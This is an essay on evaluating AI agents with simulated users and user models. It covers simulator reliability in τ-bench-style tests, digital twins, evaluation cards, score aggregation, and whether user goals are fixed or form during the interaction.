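The conversations show how simulated users produce a poor ranking of agents. One person wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced image files for the logo and banner, and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real person complained that an app was "just like not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which line of code to change. An agent that is bad at finding bugs would do much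 better with the simulated user.

It isn't always clear what counts as a fault, though. Another person who wanted to start a YouTube channel picked alternate history as the topic after an agent suggested it. With a new agent, the simulated user picked internet mysteries instead. This counts as a serious departure from the person's goal under the new measures but gets full marks on two of the older ones. Yet the real person hadn't decided on a topic before the conversation and might also have chosen internet mysteries if the new agent had made them sound good. A transcript can't show whether they would have, since it contains only the choice they made with the first agent.

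### Does the simulated user follow its instructions?

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether simulated users follow the evaluator's instructions, rather than whether they are realistic. It used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Seven models played the customer, from GPT-4.1 mini (2025) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026). The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer.

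In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. The standard is strict because a customer has to satisfy every applicable criterion, and each task has 5.7 on average. A customer that satisfied each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass in only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of conversations. But the language model that graded the customers also missed some errors, passing 23 of the 54 telecom conversations on every criterion even though the customer had failed to carry out a required step.

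Simulated customers fairly rarely abandoned or changed their goal, but doing so lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 percentage points. The most common error, giving information before the agent asked for it, lowered it by only about 4. But it also made the job easier, since the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with such customers and earned the same reward. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, though Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%.

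Jain and Sandhu stress that they measure whether simulated users follow their instructions, not whether they behave realistically. One simulated customer opened with his name and phone number, which the instructions forbade, and another claimed to have turned off airplane mode without doing it, but real customers do these things too. Whether obedience or realism matters depends on the test. If a task checks whether the agent asks for missing information, a customer who volunteers it spoils the test, however realistic that is.

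### Which claims still need people?

Simulated users need the least realism when the goal is to find faults. As with Rushby's autopilot search, one plausible conversation in which an agent refunds the wrong order is enough to prove that the agent can make that mistake, however rare such customers are. Someone still has to read the conversation, because the simulated customer may have caused the failure. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that the agent has none, since simulated customers who are polite and explain everything won't trigger the faults that curt ones would.

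Simulation is also good for repeated comparisons, such as testing an agent before and after an update with the same simulated customers. The result applies to those simulated customers. It is more convincing if several simulators agree, but they may share the same biases. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found similar gaps across all 31 of their simulators. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) adds that evaluators should check whether repeated runs with an unchanged agent give stable results, because otherwise they can't attribute a difference to the update.

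A claim such as "our agent resolves 80% of requests" needs testing with people, though perhaps not many. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and level of difficulty. The evaluator could also use the repeated tasks to correct the simulated figure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and people repeat a random 200 of them. If the agent succeeds in 79% of those 200 with simulated users and 63% with people, subtracting the 16-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 64% for all 1,000. Another agent would need its own correction, because it might benefit more or less from the simulated users' cooperation.

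Real users are hardest to replace when the verdict is about what they believe or feel, such as whether they understood an explanation or now trust the system too much. An instruction like Mei Davis's leaves those beliefs and feelings to the language model. The six models that Pohl and colleagues tested couldn't reproduce how people change their minds, and GPT-5.1 rated the agent too highly.

Recruiting people doesn't automatically solve this, because the people in the τ-bench comparisons were acting too. Someone who plays Mei Davis isn't in debt and won't get the $54.04. They also know exactly what they want, because the researchers told them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants hadn't played their part well enough, which may have excluded some of the most careless customers. The sessions that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues collected are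 better evidence in this respect, because those users had their own goals and could change them.

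## Is one model or one score enough for different users and purposes?

MIMESIS-9B was a good stand-in for customers but a poor one for people who commission apps, so the best user model for one evaluation may be a bad choice for the next. This seems to count against using a single model, but researchers who use a separate model for every problem can fail to notice that two of their problems are closely related.

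### Two repairs for one mismatch

According to Sreedharan, the problems of explanation and value alignment both begin when a system does something other than what its user expected. An explanation changes the user's expectation to fit the behaviour, while alignment changes the behaviour so that its outcome fits the expectation.

The robot that can't reach the good tea bags could repair the mismatch by explaining that the shelf is too high and serving cheap tea, or by asking the owner to pass it the good tea bags. Both repairs depend on the owner thinking the robot can reach the shelf, so an evaluator who finds this out once can use it to judge both. The evaluator can also compare the explanation, which takes a few seconds but leaves the owner with cheap tea, with the request, which leads to better tea but makes the owner get up. Someone who scored only explanations, or only alignment, couldn't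 tell which repair suited this owner better.

A shared model also helps prevent double counting. If the explanation lowers the owner's expectations, the explanation has worked, and the tea now matches what the owner expects. Two separate evaluations would each record an improvement, although the tea is as bad as before. With a single model, the evaluator can see that only the owner's belief has changed.

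Zahedi and colleagues likewise complain that narrow formulations hide how studies of human–AI interaction relate to and complement each other. A common list of user variables would make studies easier to compare and show what each one assumes. Tulli and colleagues found that some papers avoid modelling people explicitly by building in fixed assumptions, for example that a varied set of plans will cover preferences the system doesn't know. They thought this worked in the situations those papers considered. But anyone using such a method elsewhere first has to find the assumption, which would be easier if every study had to fill in an entry for the user's preferences.

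These are good reasons for a common formal language and common user variables, but they give little support to a single final score.

### Different purposes need different measures

In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose an evaluation card, a short form on which researchers record what they evaluated, how, with whom, over what period, and how they checked the evaluation itself. The card lists three possible goals from an international usability standard: effectiveness (accurate and complete results without negative consequences), efficiency (little time and effort), and satisfaction (users' attitudes and comfort). Pursuing one goal can harm another. For example, a system that makes every decision automatically may be efficient but lose its users' trust.

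The length of a study matters because a new tool can seem better than it is while the novelty lasts. Ma and colleagues reviewed papers on 39 systems built on language models. Only two of the papers studied the system in everyday use, one for three days and the other for over six months. Of the 25 papers that quantified effects on use, eight reported only users' ratings.

Such studies would miss the harms described in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Someone who talks to an AI companion every day for months may start to feel and decide differently, even though each reply passes a safety test. Someone else may rely on a sympathetic chatbot for their mental health and put off seeing a professional. Both users might still give every conversation the highest rating.

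Supporters of a single model can reply that it may produce several measures, and that it can represent slow harm if the user's state carries over from one conversation to the next. Suppose each conversation makes a lonely user 1% less likely to call a friend on a given evening, an effect far too small to detect in a test of one conversation. After 100 conversations, the chance of a call has fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of what it was. But the model can represent this harm only if the evaluator thought to include calls to friends as a variable. A model built to predict how long people take to book a train has no such variable, and adding every variable that any evaluation might need would make the model impossible to estimate.

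There is also an easier way to test for slow harms. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments with people have linked a model's behaviour to a harm, evaluators can test for that behaviour without involving people each time, for instance by checking how often an AI companion discourages its user from going out. They would still have to check the link again for new kinds of users, because the same remark may affect a lonely teenager and a busy parent differently. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current tests for assuming a "universal" user.

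### How well can a model imitate one particular person?

An evaluator could try to avoid the universal user by building a digital twin of each person, which is a language model that has detailed information about them and answers as they would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They measured accuracy like this:

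Accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Here are the averages, along with how well the answers correlated across people:

| Source of the predicted answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
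| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Their twins might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

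On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the people they represented, and varied less than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, twins were also more likely than people to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations, so an evaluator who used them would overestimate how well users understand a recommender. The main results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall.

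The latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gets better results. The researchers gave the model two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults as well as survey answers. It matched the person's answer on 72.8% of the questions in a long-running social survey, compared with 60.4% when given only demographics. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated 79.5% of their answers. The simulations also matched the person's answers more often than they matched those of a model given no information about that person, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found.

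The two studies used different models and different questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the better model. The improvement also didn't extend to games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and surveys didn't make predictions about these games more accurate, and predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when there is something to gain. This is a problem for evaluators, who mostly need to know what users will do.

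Knowing what someone thinks now may also be of little help in predicting how they will react to something new. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) reports on a test in which language models read interviews with 54 people. The best result was 77.6% for inferring people's current beliefs but 68.6% for predicting their answers in new situations. People's own repeated answers in those situations agreed 85.7% of the time. One model's predictions for new situations got slightly worse as it read more of the interviews. An evaluator predicting how someone will react to an unfamiliar system faces the same problem.

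### The missing variety

Many evaluators don't need to simulate each individual accurately if the simulated group gives the right overall result. For *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), Nielsen Norman Group asked 604 people and 120 simulated respondents to name the field that studies people's needs and turns them into product recommendations. About 70% of the people and 84% of the simulated respondents used a term related to "UX" (user experience). Both groups therefore supported the conclusion that no other name had replaced UX, but the simulated group gave far fewer distinct answers.

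Whether the difference between simulated and real users matters depends on the question. The people with unusual answers barely affected the survey's conclusion, but a job-search assistant that understood only the UX terms would fail them. It would fail 30% of the real users but only 16% of the simulated ones.

The Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and also make some answers look nearly universal. An evaluator using them could then find too little variety within each group and too much disagreement between groups.

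A common set of user variables is still possible, because two people can have different values for the same variable. But all this shows that the values are hard to fill in, and that a language model's guess is a poor substitute for finding them out. Evaluators can make the job easier by concentrating on differences that change the verdict. In the tea example, it matters whether the owner knows about the kettle, and probably not how old they are. The cold cup was worth 1.5 to the new owner and 4.5 to the owner who knew about the kettle. If half of all owners are new, the average is 3, which describes neither of them. Reporting both numbers and how common each kind of owner is would be more useful, just as separate success rates for speakers of different dialects can show a failure that the average hides.

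### Adding up the scores

Even with a perfect model of every user, combining measures into a single score raises the same problem as combining reward and cost did for the tea robots. For example, consider two hypothetical tutoring chatbots, one that gives students the answers and one that coaches them.

| Tutor | Today's exercise | Test without help a month later | Total if today counts for 70% | Total if both count equally |
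|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Coaches | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The ranking reverses when today's exercise counts for 60% of the total. Whether it should count for more or less than that depends on what the tutor is for, so we can't determine it by collecting more data about the students' performance.

Weights can also hide in the way an evaluator puts measures on a common scale. A common method gives the best system on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0, with the others in between. If we compare only these two tutors and weight both measures equally, they tie at 0.5. Now suppose we add a third tutor that does badly on today's exercise or on the later test:

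| Third tutor's scores (today, later) | Gives answers | Coaches | Third tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 55 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 80, 0 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The third tutor comes last in both cases, but its scores determine which of the other two wins. A very low score on one measure stretches the scale for that measure, so the difference between the other two tutors on it counts for less, even though the official weights stay equal.

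A school that can afford only one tutor still has to make a value judgement, even if the evaluator doesn't add up the scores. If the evaluator reports the 60% threshold, the school only has to decide whether today's exercise should get more or less than 60% of the weight, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact weight. If one tutor were better on both measures, the school wouldn't need weights. The school can also first rule out any tutor that leaves students worse off than having none, however good the students' exercises look, and then compare the remaining tutors.

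A single score is fine when the person making the decision has already chosen how to weigh different outcomes against each other, as NYNEX did by pricing each second of call time. It is riskier in a public benchmark, where the benchmark's creators choose the weights for everyone who reads the ranking. Even a reward of 1 or 0, as in τ-bench, involves such a choice, because a nearly correct order gets the same 0 as a disastrous one.

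### Wishes that form along the way

All these calculations assume that the user wants something definite. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged a similar assumption in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). At a Xerox research centre, she filmed people using a photocopier with a help system that tried to guide them by inferring their plan. The system matched their actions to steps in procedures its designers had foreseen. But it could detect only a few events, such as button presses, so it missed confusion that anyone in the room would have noticed.

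Suchman argued that people draw on plans as they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. Someone about to canoe down rapids may choose a route carefully, but once they are in the water they respond to the current. If users of AI systems are like this, an evaluator who infers a user's plan and marks the system against it may be treating the plan as settled when the user was still working it out.

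In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) argue that people who use AI agents rarely have complete or stable intentions in advance. In their example, someone in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent suggests flying from LaGuardia for under $400, and the user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The user may not have thought about that figure until the agent made its suggestion. If the agent stores that preference, it could become the default for later trips, including ones where a short journey to the airport matters more.

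*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) treats misalignment as friction between what an AI system produces and what the user values in a particular context, so misalignment can't be a property of the model alone. *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes evaluating not only whether the output meets the user's goal but also how the user and the system reach an interpretation that is good enough for the task.

In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued against the situated-action researchers that formal models can represent situated action, because a model can take the current situation as input at every step and adjust its actions. This is a good reply to the objection that a formal model has to contain a fixed plan. A policy specifies what to do in every state, so a canoeist's policy can cover many different currents. Carroll and colleagues' framework also lets the system's actions change what the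 user wants.

We could model the traveller this way too. Suppose people who first see a LaGuardia flight will go to JFK only if it saves them at least $100, while people who first see a cheap JFK flight will go there to save $50. A model with one fixed threshold would be wrong about at least one group. Letting the threshold depend on the first suggestion could correct this, but only if the evaluator knew that the order mattered.

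Vera and Simon's reply therefore answers only part of Suchman's objection. A formal model can represent improvised behaviour, but someone has to list what might influence that behaviour, and they may not know until they have watched people use the system. The list may be nearly complete for returning a water bottle to a shop, but it won't be for choosing a topic for a YouTube channel with an agent's help. For the second task, an evaluator could use a measure that doesn't require a fixed goal, such as the number of messages a user needs to correct a misunderstanding, and read some of the conversations to find out what the model left out.

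### A common language with separate parts

A compromise is for researchers to share a formal language and its main distinctions, such as the one between what users want and what they expect, but to build a separate user module for each kind of evaluation. They would report the scores separately and check each module against real people for its intended use. The modules might look like this:

| System | What the user module must represent | Scores | Check with real people |
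|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Beliefs about what the robot can do | Surprise, quality of the result | Ask what they expect before the robot acts |
| Flight-booking agent | Trade-offs that form during the conversation | Price, travel time, decisions made without asking | Watch them book trips they will take |
| Tutor | Knowledge, effort, reasons for using the tutor | Today's exercise, later test without help | Test them again after a month |
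| AI companion | Mood, reliance and friendships over time | Satisfaction, well-being, time with friends | Follow them for months |

Each use of a model needs its own check because a model can be good at prediction and still bad at comparing systems. *DT²*, by Amad and van der Schaar, studies simulators of real-world systems in general. It proves that when a simulator has limited capacity, training it to predict each next step as accurately as possible can leave it worse than it could be at ranking candidate policies. The same could easily happen with simulated users. Suppose 90 of every 100 messages to a shop are routine and 10 are decisions about whether to accept an offer. A small model will predict the most messages correctly by concentrating on the routine ones, but it may then be bad at comparing two shop assistants that differ only in how customers respond to their offers.

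Meeting this standard would take far more testing than is usual now. Only five of the 39 papers that Ma and colleagues reviewed had more than 30 participants. A more modest start would be to share a form for describing evaluations, such as the SPHERE card. In a small trial, two doctoral students planned how to reproduce a study from outside their own field, first from the paper alone and then with its card. One had planned only the user study, and added the automated evaluation and the case study after seeing the card. Two students are too few to prove much, and the card has no entry for what participants wanted or what they believed about the system. Adding those entries would take researchers little effort and would record the main assumptions of a user model.

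The compromise seems better than either extreme, provided that the modules share some variables. If every evaluation had its own user model, a system could do well in all of them without serving anyone well. For example, a chatbot might follow each answer with an explanation that takes two minutes to read. An evaluation that assumes users read everything would show that they understand the answers better, while one that assumes users skip the explanations would show that the explanations add no time. The chatbot would score well on both, but no user would get the better understanding without spending the two minutes. If the evaluations shared a variable for how much of an explanation people read, both would have to use the same figure, which researchers could measure.
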